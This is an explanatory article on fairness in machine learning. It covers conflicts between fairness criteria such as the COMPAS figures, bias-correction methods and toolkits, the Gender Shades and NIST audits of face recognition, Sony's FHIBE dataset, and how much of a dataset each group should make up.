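The identity follows from counting. Out of *N* people, *pN* are arrested again, and the program flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who were not arrested again gives the false positive rate.

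Suppose the program has a positive predictive value of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 20% in the other.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| Wrongly flagged (making 30% of all flags wrong) | 150 | 60 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 800 |
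| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 60 / 800 = 7.5% |

An innocent member of the first group is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the second, even though flags are equally reliable in both groups and the program misses the same share of the people it should flag. No change to the data or the model can avoid this while the base rates, PPV and FNR stay the same. If a developer required a false positive rate of 30% in both groups and kept the FNR at 0.3, the program would wrongly flag 240 people in the second group and correctly flag 140. Only 37% of flags in that group would be correct, compared with 70% in the first.

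At about the same time, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. They considered three conditions: a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group (calibration), the average score among people who have the outcome should be the same in every group, and so should the average score among people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the program predicts perfectly.

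Leavy and colleagues illustrate the conflict with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to assess the risk of reoffending. Among defendants it rated high-risk, 63% of African Americans and 59% of White people reoffended, so a high rating meant roughly the same for both groups. But among African Americans who did not reoffend, it rated 805 high-risk and 990 low-risk, a false positive rate of 45%, compared with 23% for White defendants. (Leavy and colleagues give 47% for African Americans because the total they use is too small.)

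Only part of that gap in false positive rates was mathematically unavoidable. COMPAS missed 48% of the White defendants who reoffended but only 28% of the African Americans who did. If it had missed 28% of both groups, with its flags as reliable as before, the false positive rate for White defendants would have been 32%, according to the identity. That would leave a gap of about 12 or 13 points, which someone could remove only by giving up another criterion.

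The criteria also differ in how far they depend on the records being right. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, use a distinction between measures that preserve bias and measures that transform it. A model that repeated all of the company's 1,000 hiring decisions would make no errors when measured against them, so its error rates would be equal for women and men, but it would accept 50% of men and 25% of women. Someone who chooses equal error rates therefore assumes that the past decisions were right, or at least good enough. Equal acceptance rates don't require that assumption, but anyone who chooses them has to believe that the groups ought to be accepted at the same rate.

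### Which kind of bias is it?

Recent experiments show that a method can help with one kind of bias and do damage with another. They build on *How to be fair?* (2024), which describes a "fair world" where a chosen fairness criterion holds and treats real data as a distorted picture of it. Label bias means that some people's outcomes are recorded wrongly, as with the use of costs in the healthcare case. With selection bias, the dataset contains the wrong mixture of people.

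Since nobody can observe the fair world, Legast and colleagues built substitutes for it. They took data on Portuguese school students and on students at an online university, in which the sexes had similar results, and assumed that everyone had the grade they deserved. They then added bias to the data, with male students as the disadvantaged group because their pass rates were already slightly lower. To create label bias, they lowered male students' scores by an adjustable amount and added random noise. On a scale from 0 to 20 with a pass mark of 10, a setting of 0.3 takes off 3 marks. Ignoring the noise, a student who earned 12 now gets 9 and fails. To create the most severe kind of selection bias, they deleted male students who had succeeded and female students who had not.

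They trained models on the damaged files with eight correction methods and tested them on both the damaged and the original versions. One method, reject option classification, changes the model's least certain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other group until a chosen criterion is met. It was one of the two best methods against label bias when the criterion was equal acceptance rates. Under the severe selection bias, it made the model unfair to the advantaged group. Reweighing improved fairness and accuracy under that selection bias, which makes sense because it restores the weight of the kinds of people who had gone missing from the data.

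Testing on the damaged data gave nearly the opposite ranking. With label bias, the best methods scored poorly, and some that scored well had lost much of their accuracy when measured on the original data. A developer normally has only the equivalent of the damaged data, and so can't find the right method by picking the one with the best score.

These results also change how we should interpret the supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Besides reweighing, Kamiran and Calders describe "massaging", which changes the recorded outcomes of people near the borderline. For the 1,000 applicants, it would change 60 rejected women to accepted and 60 accepted men to rejected, so that both groups have a 40% acceptance rate. Because this changes 120 records, a model that predicted the new records perfectly would be only 88% accurate on the old ones. Kamiran and Calders proved that a perfect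 predictor must lose this much accuracy to equalise the acceptance rates if the number of acceptances stays the same.

They measured accuracy against the original labels because any alternative would require assumptions about who had been mislabelled, though they recognised that this is debatable when the labels are biased. But if those 60 women deserved acceptance and those 60 men did not, the old file has 120 errors, and correcting them does not reduce accuracy. Legast and colleagues found no trade-off when they tested against the labels they had assumed to be fair. If instead the applicants chose between jobs A and B as described above, and the company judged each of them correctly, massaging would add 120 errors to a file that had none.

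Not everything that these methods take as given is a value judgement. Which kind of bias affected a file is a question of fact, and a developer can sometimes answer it. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) presents a method in which the developer writes a short program stating how the bias is assumed to have arisen and how likely it was to affect a record. In a test on artificial data with a bias probability of 0.3, the method was most accurate when the developer's figure was correct. The paper suggests estimating the figure from a small set of records that also have unbiased labels. That could work in the healthcare case, but for job applicants someone would first have to define a deserved acceptance. Legast and colleagues explicitly leave aside what should count as fair and start from an assumed fair world.

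### Toolkits and their metrics

Developers can choose from many ready-made fairness tools. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) collected 62 free software tools, of which 32% were still actively maintained. The toolkit AIF360 alone offers 70 fairness metrics and 10 techniques for reducing bias, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025). *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use such toolkits and found that 37.9% corrected the data before training, most often by resampling it.

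Having 70 metrics makes it easier to examine a model from several sides, but many of them conflict when base rates differ, so a developer can usually find one that the model passes and another that it fails. The choice of metric also affects how well a correction works. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) tests weights found by a computer search instead of a formula like reweighing's, and reports that how well they work depends on the fairness objective.

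Two methods that reach the same score can still treat people differently. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) found that correction methods differed significantly in how many people's results they changed, in which direction and for whom. Baumann (2025), in the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where a constraint meant to increase fairness leaves some subgroups significantly worse off. A metric that compares only the averages of two large groups would not reveal this.

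Software documentation often gives little help with these choices. Defrance and colleagues searched the online documentation of 13 methods in AIF360 for basic facts. For three, including reweighing and the disparate impact remover, they could not find which definition of fairness the method is designed to satisfy. A developer who follows the documentation could reweigh the company's 1,000 applicants by sex without having to consider which job each person had applied for.

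## Which differences between people should a dataset cover?

In the hiring example, the company could correct only for traits it had recorded. Someone collecting new data can choose what to record, but still can't cover every difference between people, because the number of combinations of traits grows too quickly.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a developer wants photographs for face software and cares about four traits: sex (2 categories), skin type (6), age (5 bands) and region of ancestry (20). The number of combinations, or cells, is

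$$2 \times 6 \times 5 \times 20 = 1{,}200$$

With 100 images per cell, the developer needs 120,000 images. One hundred per cell is not excessive, because if the software gets 10 of them wrong, its true error rate for such people could easily be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. Each extra yes-or-no trait, such as whether the person wears glasses, doubles the number of cells, so adding one brings the total to 2,400 cells and 240,000 images. Adding ten instead of one would require nearly 123 million images.

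Covering each trait separately would take far fewer images. With 100 people from each region, a set of 2,000 images could also include hundreds of people of each skin type and in each age band. But it would have fewer than two images on average for each combination of traits, so it could not show that the software fails on, say, older women with dark skin.

Every dataset leaves out most of the ways in which people differ, so its makers need a reason for the traits they include. Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, consider it implausible to collect data that is diverse in every conceivable way. They found dataset makers using "diverse" for anything from ethnicity to clothing styles to weather. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, point out that the same group can look more or less diverse depending on the attribute. For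 example, a set of face photos with equal numbers of women and men might show only wealthy Londoners in their twenties.

### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known demonstration that the choice matters is a 2017 audit reported in *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). The audit tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's.

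The existing test sets were of little use for this. One US government set had only 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people. Buolamwini and Gebru instead collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned populations. A dermatologist gave each face one of six Fitzpatrick skin types, a medical scale from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The researchers then merged types I to III as "lighter" and IV to VI as "darker". The programs made these errors:

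| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The overall figures reveal little about the failures on darker-skinned women. An audit of men alone would have found no problem with Face++, which did equally well on darker and lighter men. The overall error rate also depends on how many people from each group are in the test set. If IBM's program had been tested on the government set and its error rate for each group had stayed the same, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12%, because that set contained so few darker-skinned women.

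Earlier researchers looked for such gaps using other categories. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study that reported no effect of ethnicity on this task, but it sorted people only into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". A test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grouped people by country of origin, and none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean. These studies tested different software, so the categories may not fully explain their results, but neither study could have measured results for darker-skinned women separately.

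Gender Shades has gaps too. It uses only official portraits of politicians, so it can't show how the programs treat teenagers, for instance. Annotators labelled each politician as female or male based on names, titles and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru also caution that skin colour may not cause the errors, since it may go together with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data.

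All three companies released new versions within about six months. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, the gap between the best- and worst-classified groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women. Five companies are a small sample, but the results suggest that firms fix the gaps that somebody has measured and published.

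In 2019, NIST published a much larger study of software that judges whether two photographs show the same person. It used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from the files of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019), a repost of NIST's statement, reports that most of the algorithms were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. The categories came from the agencies' records. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) explains that the police mugshots had race labels but the other collections had only country of birth. NIST treated country of birth as a reasonable stand-in for race in 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

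NIST still runs these tests. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* compares false matches across 50 groups, defined by five regions, five age bands and two sexes. It does not group people by skin type, so the results would not show a gap between lighter- and darker-skinned people of the same age and sex from the same region. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that some of the gaps NIST does measure were shrinking among the newest programs that estimate age from a face.

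### Race, skin tone and hue

People who agree that a dataset should cover differences in appearance can still record those differences in several ways. FairFace, which Kimmo Kärkkäinen and Jungseock Joo published in 2021, sorts about 108,000 faces into seven racial groups, including Black, Indian and Southeast Asian. A developer can use it to check whether software works worse for one of those groups. But the labels don't capture variation within each group. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided racial labels partly because developers who tested software only on lighter-skinned Black Americans would learn little about how well it works for darker-skinned ones. They also noted that racial categories vary between countries and change over time. Zaid Khan and Yun Fu showed in 2021 that face datasets can define racial categories with the same name differently, and that some categories are much less consistent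 than others.

Skin type is easier to see in a photograph, but the Fitzpatrick scale has its own bias toward lighter skin. Dermatologists use it to assess the risk of skin cancer, and Buolamwini and Gebru note that three of its six types can apply to people perceived as White, which leaves only a few coarse categories for most of the world. The sociologist Ellis Monk worked with Google on a ten-step alternative, the Monk scale, which makes finer distinctions among darker skin tones. In 2023 William Thong and colleagues at Sony pointed out that the usual scale runs only from light to dark, and added a measure of hue, from red to yellow, which can separate two people whose skin is equally light. Splitting each of the six skin types in the earlier count into a redder and a yellower half would double the 1,200 cells again.

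Merging the steps hides differences too. In 2025 Sony released FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing software. The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) gives the scores of a face detector called MTCNN for six skin types. They range from 0.63 for the darkest to 0.72 for the second lightest, then drop to 0.68 for the lightest. Merging the six types into two would give about 0.65 for darker skin and 0.71 for lighter, hiding the drop at the light end. But finer scales are harder to apply. When the dataset's makers compared its labels for visible skin tone with those of their own specialists, agreement was about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.95 for beards and moustaches.

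Some critics object to the categories themselves. Zhao and colleagues warn that putting people into racial categories may endorse the false idea that races are natural rather than social groups, and that recording gender as binary reinforces the view that there are only two. This worry is serious for training data because a model that learns seven races will assign every later face to one of them. But some investigations need the categories. If a landlord turns people away because he considers them Black, an investigator needs to know what race others take them to be, which a skin tone measurement won't capture. Buolamwini and Gebru accept racial labels for some purposes, such as checking predictions of reoffending. The best coding therefore depends partly on what kind of wrong the investigator is looking for.

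### How Sony built FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) documents the choices behind its dataset, FHIBE, in unusual detail. FHIBE contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom agreed to take part. Its terms forbid using the images to train AI, except for methods that detect or reduce bias.

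The team asked for pronouns instead of sex or gender identity because people usually share their pronouns publicly, while disclosing the other two can put some people at risk. They asked for ancestry by region instead of race because no system of racial categories works worldwide, though they concede that many people don't know their full ancestry. People described themselves, so annotators did not have to guess these traits. The team also collected information on disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but released only summary figures for these to protect privacy. A developer therefore can't use FHIBE's labels to check whether software works worse for disabled people. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*, Alice Xiang, who led the project, describes ethics in AI as "balancing competing priorities", which in this case were privacy and testing for bias.

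Outside companies recruited the participants. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to be legal adults and pass a short English test. Residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four American states could not take part. Participants earned at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment was 12 times that. They can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money.

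The plan was to have roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but the result was far from equal. The dataset has 6,057 images of people aged 18 to 29 and 484 of people aged 60 or over. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. When Xiang and colleagues divide the set by pronoun, age, ancestry and skin type, 1,234 combinations have at least one image, but the median combination has only nine.

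Fraud made the imbalance worse. The recruiting companies offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit strangers' photographs. The team removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely than the rest to show older people, people with lighter skin and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry. The team also checked a random sample of 400 of the remaining participants, found pictures of 14 online and removed those people too.

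The team had to collect 28,703 images to end up with 10,318. The images cost about $308,500, or roughly $30 for each one kept. Checking, legal services and a data platform cost another $450,000. At $30 each, the 120,000 images in the earlier count would cost about $3.6 million, before salaries or other fixed costs.

When the team tested existing software on FHIBE, the groups it performed worst on more often included older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But the pattern varied between programs. One face detector did worst on fairly light-skinned men of African ancestry, and another did best on women of the same ancestry and skin type. The gaps were much larger when people were grouped by both skin tone and ancestry than by either trait alone, so a skin tone scale is a poor substitute for information about ancestry. Some of that increase may be chance, since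 the gap between the best and worst results tends to grow as groups become smaller and more numerous.

BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, also produced stereotypes. It sometimes answered a neutral question about a person's job with "prostitute" or "drug dealer", and these answers correlated with the person's gender and ancestry.

The most useful results came from the less obvious labels. Software for checking whether two photographs show the same person was less accurate for women, and the team traced this to women's more varied hairstyles. With hairstyle labels, a developer could work on this cause directly, when they might otherwise collect more pictures of women.

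### Scraped faces and synthetic people

Collecting pictures from the web is much cheaper. IBM did this for Diversity in Faces, a dataset meant to help researchers find bias. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) recounts that the company chose a varied set of faces from Flickr photographs with permissive licences and labelled their features. IBM soon faced a lawsuit under an Illinois law on biometric data because the people in the pictures had not consented, as did Microsoft and Google, which had used the dataset. IBM withdrew it. Other collections of Flickr photographs that included people had been available for years without any lawsuits, so labelling faces to study fairness seems to have increased the legal risk.

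Scraped collections do have the advantage of visual variety. People who take pictures of themselves for a project tend to stand in the middle of the frame, close to the camera, and Xiang and colleagues found that FHIBE's images were less visually varied than those in three large scraped datasets. Asking for consent can thus reduce visual variety while making it easier to control the diversity of the people pictured.

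Developers could also generate pictures of people who don't exist. A program could fill all 1,200 cells with 100 faces each at little cost and without asking anyone for a photograph. But Xiang argues that the developer then has to specify even more, because nothing appears in the pictures unless a person or program puts it there. She compares this to asking an artist to draw all of humanity. The artist might vary the skin tones and facial features but give everyone similar bodies and clothes and a middle-class American home.

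In 2024 Cedric Whitney and Justin Norman described a related danger, "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data makes a dataset look more representative than it is and gives developers false confidence. The face generator behind PULSE, which produced mostly white faces, shows how this could happen. If a generator was trained on few pictures of elderly Central Asian women, a developer can still use it to make 100 more, and the dataset will seem to cover that group well. But the new pictures can't add much information about these women beyond what was in the original data.

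### Can the task decide?

One sensible answer is that a dataset's purpose should determine which traits it covers. Zhao and colleagues advise dataset makers to select the variables most relevant to the task and to explain what they leave out. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga similarly say that the context suggests which attributes are relevant. This rules out many traits, since a dataset for speech transcription needs a range of accents but not of eye colours. It also makes part of the choice factual, because a developer can measure whether a trait affects accuracy.

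But relevance in this sense does not always pick out the traits that people worry about. The FHIBE supplement measures the gap between two groups as

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{median score of the worst group}}{\text{median score of the best group}}$$

For MTCNN, the gap between people of African and Asian ancestry was 0.12, while the gap between people lying down and people swimming was 0.38. For two programs that outline people in a picture, the gap between people playing a musical instrument and people brushing their teeth was 0.33. Few people would accept the size of the gap as a general rule for what to collect, since it would put musicians before people of African ancestry. They might object that people can stop playing an instrument but can't change their ancestry, or that errors linked to ancestry add to a long history of discrimination. These are good reasons, but they are moral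 ones. The ranking can also change with the use. The maker of a self-driving car might put people lying down first, because missing one could be fatal.

In practice, a developer can test whether a trait is relevant only if somebody has labelled it. Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people in FHIBE but for lighter-skinned people in another dataset, FACET. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at images in which most of the body was visible, they found no significant difference by skin tone for one of the detectors. They could not have made that comparison without labels for the position of the body.

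Face recognition shows why someone has to decide which failures matter. The software can miss a true match or declare a false one, and NIST says that which error matters more depends heavily on the application. The two errors also have different causes. Missed matches often come from poor photographs, for instance when the lighting is too dim for dark skin or the camera is at the wrong height for someone very tall. False matches occur even with excellent photographs, mainly because different people have similar faces, and some groups may suffer more of them because the training data included too few of their members. Someone trying to prevent missed matches would therefore collect pictures with varied lighting and camera angles, while someone trying to prevent false matches would collect pictures of many people of the same sex, age and region, so that the software learns to tell them apart.

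The choice between missed matches and false ones is sometimes easy. Most phone owners would rather try twice to unlock their phone than let a stranger in. The choice is harder for the police, because a missed match may leave a suspect unfound and a false one may lead them to arrest the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition as of March 2026. One of those arrested was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when she was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A police force that considers such arrests worse than missed suspects has a reason to spend money on pictures of people who look alike, while one that disagrees has a reason to spend it on badly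 lit pictures.

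## How large a share should each group have?

Sony planned for equal numbers in FHIBE's 50 groups. Another team might have matched each group's share of the world's population, or collected extra pictures of people underrepresented in earlier datasets. Someone could reasonably call any of these datasets diverse.

### Three concepts of diversity

*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the disagreement with the 2017 Vaisakhi celebration in Vancouver, a Sikh festival attended by about 50,000 people, most of them Sikhs. One could say that the crowd was not religiously diverse, because nearly everyone had the same religion. One could also call it diverse, either because the main branches of North American Sikhism were there in proportion to their size, or because most of the crowd, unlike most Canadians, were not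 Christians.

The first answer relies on egalitarian diversity, which is highest when every category has an equal share. The answer about branches of Sikhism relies on representative diversity, which is highest when the shares match those in a chosen reference population. The comparison with Christians relies on normic diversity, which is departure from the group people treat as the norm. In this sense, people who are all alike can be as diverse as possible, and a single person can be diverse, as in the phrase "diverse students". The norm doesn't have to be the majority, since men could still be the norm in a patriarchal society with slightly more women than men.

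Fazelpour and De-Arteaga use these concepts to clear up some apparent contradictions in machine learning research. Some researchers had reported that making a dataset more diverse conflicts with covering the full range of cases, while others had found no conflict. According to Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, the two sides had different concepts in mind. When groups differ in size, a dataset with equal shares won't match the population, but one with proportional shares will.

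They also give an example in which four ethnic groups make up 40%, 20%, 20% and 20% of a population. The largest group has long held most positions of power, and the fourth has been shut out of them. The table compares three datasets, G1 to G3, with one that has the same proportions as the population.

| Dataset | Shares of the four groups | Blau's index | Distance from the population | Share outside the dominant group |
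|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| G2 | 60%, 20%, 20%, 0% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| G3 | 0%, 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.56 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Copy of the population | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 0.72 | 0 | 0.60 |

Blau's index is a common measure of egalitarian diversity. If $p_i$ is the share of group *i* in the dataset, the index is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

which is the chance that two entries drawn at random (putting the first one back) come from different groups. The distance from the population is

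$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $q_i$ is the group's share of the population. It equals the fraction of the dataset that a developer would have to replace to get an exact match, so a lower number means more representative diversity. The last column is a simple measure of normic diversity.

G1 has the most equal shares. G2 and G3 tie on Blau's index because the index doesn't depend on which group is largest. The copy of the population is the most representative, and G3 is the least. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga suggest in their preprint that G3 might count as more representative than G2, but G3 is twice as far from the population. G3 ranks first on the normic measure, although it contains nobody from the group that makes up 40% of the population.

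Someone who finds that last result absurd can still hold a normic view, because another version of the concept lets a developer compare the dataset with an ideal mixture that favours the excluded group. If the ideal were 20%, 20%, 20% and 40%, the developer would have to replace 15% of G1 and 20% of G3 to match it, so G1 would be the more diverse. If the ideal were 10%, 20%, 20% and 50%, G3 would again be the more diverse.

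The concepts can also be combined. When the Canadian province of British Columbia set up a store of human tissue for medical research, organisers recruited a panel of citizens to discuss its ethics. Steel and colleagues report that the panel roughly followed census proportions, except that the organisers wanted at least two members of First Nations and at least two people with genetic or chronic disabilities. These minimums were higher than the groups' shares of the population because the policy could affect them disproportionately. A dataset could follow the same rule, with proportional shares for most groups and a guaranteed minimum for some. Its developer would have to say which groups get the guarantee and how large it is.

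### Representative of whom?

A developer who wants to copy the population can look up the proportions, but deciding that a dataset should be representative in this sense still takes judgement. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) trace the history of the word "representative" and show that it can describe a typical example, a miniature of the whole, a random sample, or a sample that covers everyone who matters. In a city where 5% of people belong to some minority, a miniature with 100 people has five of them, which is too few to test whether software works for that minority. Chasalow and Levy note that Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji use "user-representative" for test sets with equal numbers from each group of users, which Steel and colleagues would call egalitarian.

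A sample that was a perfect miniature of the population would avoid many of these difficulties. The statistician Anders Kiaer, who proposed representative sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, compared a sample and its population to a small barrel and a large one with the same contents throughout. Chasalow and Levy explain that no sample can fully achieve this, because nobody can check every variable, let alone every combination of them. In 1934 Jerzy Neyman applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling instead of the sample. A statistician can take far more people from a small group than its size warrants and still estimate the population's average correctly, provided she knows each person's chance of selection and weights the answers to match. A dataset can therefore be informative about a population without matching its proportions.

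Neyman's method still requires a population to sample from. Steel and colleagues point out that an engineering department's staff might match the gender mix of recent engineering PhDs but not that of the university's undergraduates. Whether the staff count as representative depends on the comparison group, as with the pictures of chief executives. A product's own failures can also shape the population. If speech software has always worked badly for people with a certain accent, few of them will be customers, and a dataset that matches the customers will contain few of their voices.

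People's ideals can influence the choice without their noticing. In 1929 Robert and Helen Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana. They had looked for a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life", yet they also wanted one with few Black or foreign-born residents, which they admitted was unusual for an industrial city. They left Muncie's growing Black population out of their results. Chasalow and Levy draw on the historian Sarah Igo, who concludes that the Lynds' representative community was more of an ideal than a fact.

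The date of the data matters too, for moral as well as statistical reasons. In the 1880s American life insurers charged African Americans the standard price for two-thirds of the standard benefit, citing the 1870 census and other data that showed higher death rates. Campaigners persuaded several northern states to ban the practice. According to Chasalow and Levy, the campaigners argued that figures from just after slavery could not be used to predict future death rates, and that equal treatment was a right. If it was a right, even up-to-date figures would not have justified the practice.

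Sometimes a dataset's purpose does determine how large each group's share should be. Anyone forecasting an election has to sample the people who will vote, whatever she thinks of them. Igo suggests that early Gallup polls included too few women, immigrants, African Americans and poorer people, partly because they didn't fit the pollsters' idea of a proper voter. But pollsters can eventually check their forecast against the election result, as in 1948, when they got it wrong. A developer choosing whether to represent current customers or possible ones has no such result to check the choice against.

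### Reasons for each concept

"Diverse" has more than one meaning, so a developer needs a reason for choosing one. Steel and colleagues find both moral and epistemic reasons for each concept of diversity.

The moral reason for giving groups equal shares is equal participation. The epistemic reason is that people in different positions know different things and try different approaches, so a varied group is less likely to overlook a good idea or a bad assumption. In a 2004 mathematical model by Lu Hong and Scott Page, simulated problem-solvers took turns improving a solution. Under certain conditions, a team drawn at random from a varied pool did better than a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tended to get stuck on the same solutions.

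Democracy gives a moral reason for proportional shares, since a body that speaks for the public should resemble it. Proportional shares also have an epistemic advantage when the spread of opinion in a population reflects the evidence. For example, a journalist who gives climate scientists and climate sceptics equal time misinforms the audience about the state of the science. Proportional shares avoid this only if they are based on the views of climate scientists, since the general public has a different spread of views.

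The moral reason for normic diversity is justice towards people who have been excluded. The epistemic reason comes from standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy, which holds that members of marginalised groups are often better placed to understand how unjust institutions work. Steel and colleagues give the example of a panel on sexual harassment in a field dominated by white men. Women in that field are likely to know things about the problem that the men don't. Standpoint theorists do not claim that marginalised groups gain this advantage automatically, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga stress that whether a group has it is an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

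All these epistemic reasons are about people who deliberate, such as the members of a panel or, as a later section discusses, the people who label data. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga accept that these reasons are less relevant to data such as photographs and loan records, because a dataset's mixture has its effects through the algorithm that learns from it. A photograph of an old woman may help software to recognise old women, but it doesn't add a point of view to the training set. For this kind of data, the epistemic question is mostly how accurate the software will be, and for whom.

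### How a group's share affects accuracy

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, model how a group's error falls as a dataset grows. For group *g*,

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group and *n* is the total number from all groups. The first term is error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The second is error that anybody's examples can reduce, and $\delta_g$ is what remains however much data there is. The exponents *p* and *q* set how fast the error falls. In speech recognition, for example, software may need Scottish speakers to learn a Scottish accent, but it can learn English vocabulary from everyone.

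If the total is fixed, the average error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the data is

$$\text{share}_g = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

where $\gamma_g$ is the group's share of the population and the sum runs over all groups. When groups differ only in size, every group of below-average size should get more than its share of the population, even if the developer cares only about the overall average. This is because of diminishing returns. The hundredth example from a small group teaches the model more than the ten-thousandth from a large one, by enough to outweigh the smaller number of people who benefit.

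Rolf and colleagues tested the effect of group shares on five datasets, which covered pictures of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online course records and American incomes. They kept the size of each training set fixed and varied the mixture of two groups from one extreme to the other. Overall error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training pictures of animals and vehicles, and when patients aged 55 or over made up less than 20% of the skin lesion training set. Between these extremes, overall error barely changed, but each group's error could change considerably.

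They also tried giving a small group's examples extra weight, or training the model to do as well as possible on the group where it performs worst. These methods helped most when one group had a tiny share of the data, but a better mixture would have helped more. Weighting made the results worse on the book reviews. Extra weight increases the influence of existing examples, but it doesn't add the variety that new examples would.

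### A worked example with two groups

Suppose 90% of a program's users belong to one group and 10% to another, and the developer can collect 10,000 training examples. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the program's error rate for each group depends only on the number of examples from that group, *n*, and equals $3/\sqrt{n}$. For a group with 900 examples, the error rate would be 3/30 = 10%.

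| Aim | Small group's share of the data | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the users | 10% | 3.2% | 9.5% | 3.8% |
| Lowest average error | 19% | 3.3% | 6.9% | 3.7% |
| Equal error | 50% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |

The 19% comes from the formula for the best share. With a square root, *p* is 1/2 and the exponent is 2/3, so the small group's share is $0.1^{2/3} / (0.1^{2/3} + 0.9^{2/3})$, or 0.215 / 1.147.

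Part of this choice needs little moral argument. Raising the small group's share of the data from 10% to 19% greatly reduces that group's error and also lowers the average error, while the large group's error rises by less than 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who cares about either the average user or the worse-off group should prefer 19% to 10%, the small group's share of users, unless they have a reason other than accuracy to match the user population.

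Going from 19% to 50%, by contrast, would cause about 8,200 more mistakes about the large group and prevent about 2,600 about the small one for every million decisions. Someone who counts every mistake equally will stop at 19%, but someone who thinks it unfair for people to face twice the risk of error because of their group may accept the extra mistakes. Choosing the lowest average error rate means accepting that a small group may get worse service because it is small, even though the choice can look neutral because it treats all mistakes alike.

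The answer changes again if the small group is harder to learn about, perhaps because its members speak several dialects. Suppose its error rate is $6/\sqrt{n}$, twice as high for the same number of examples. The lowest average error now requires giving the small group 27% of the data, and equal error requires giving it 80%. At 80%, both groups have an error rate of 6.7%. Compared with a dataset that matches the user population, this reduces the small group's error rate from 19% but more than doubles the rate for the other 90% of users. Someone who favoured equal error in the first case might hesitate to choose it here.

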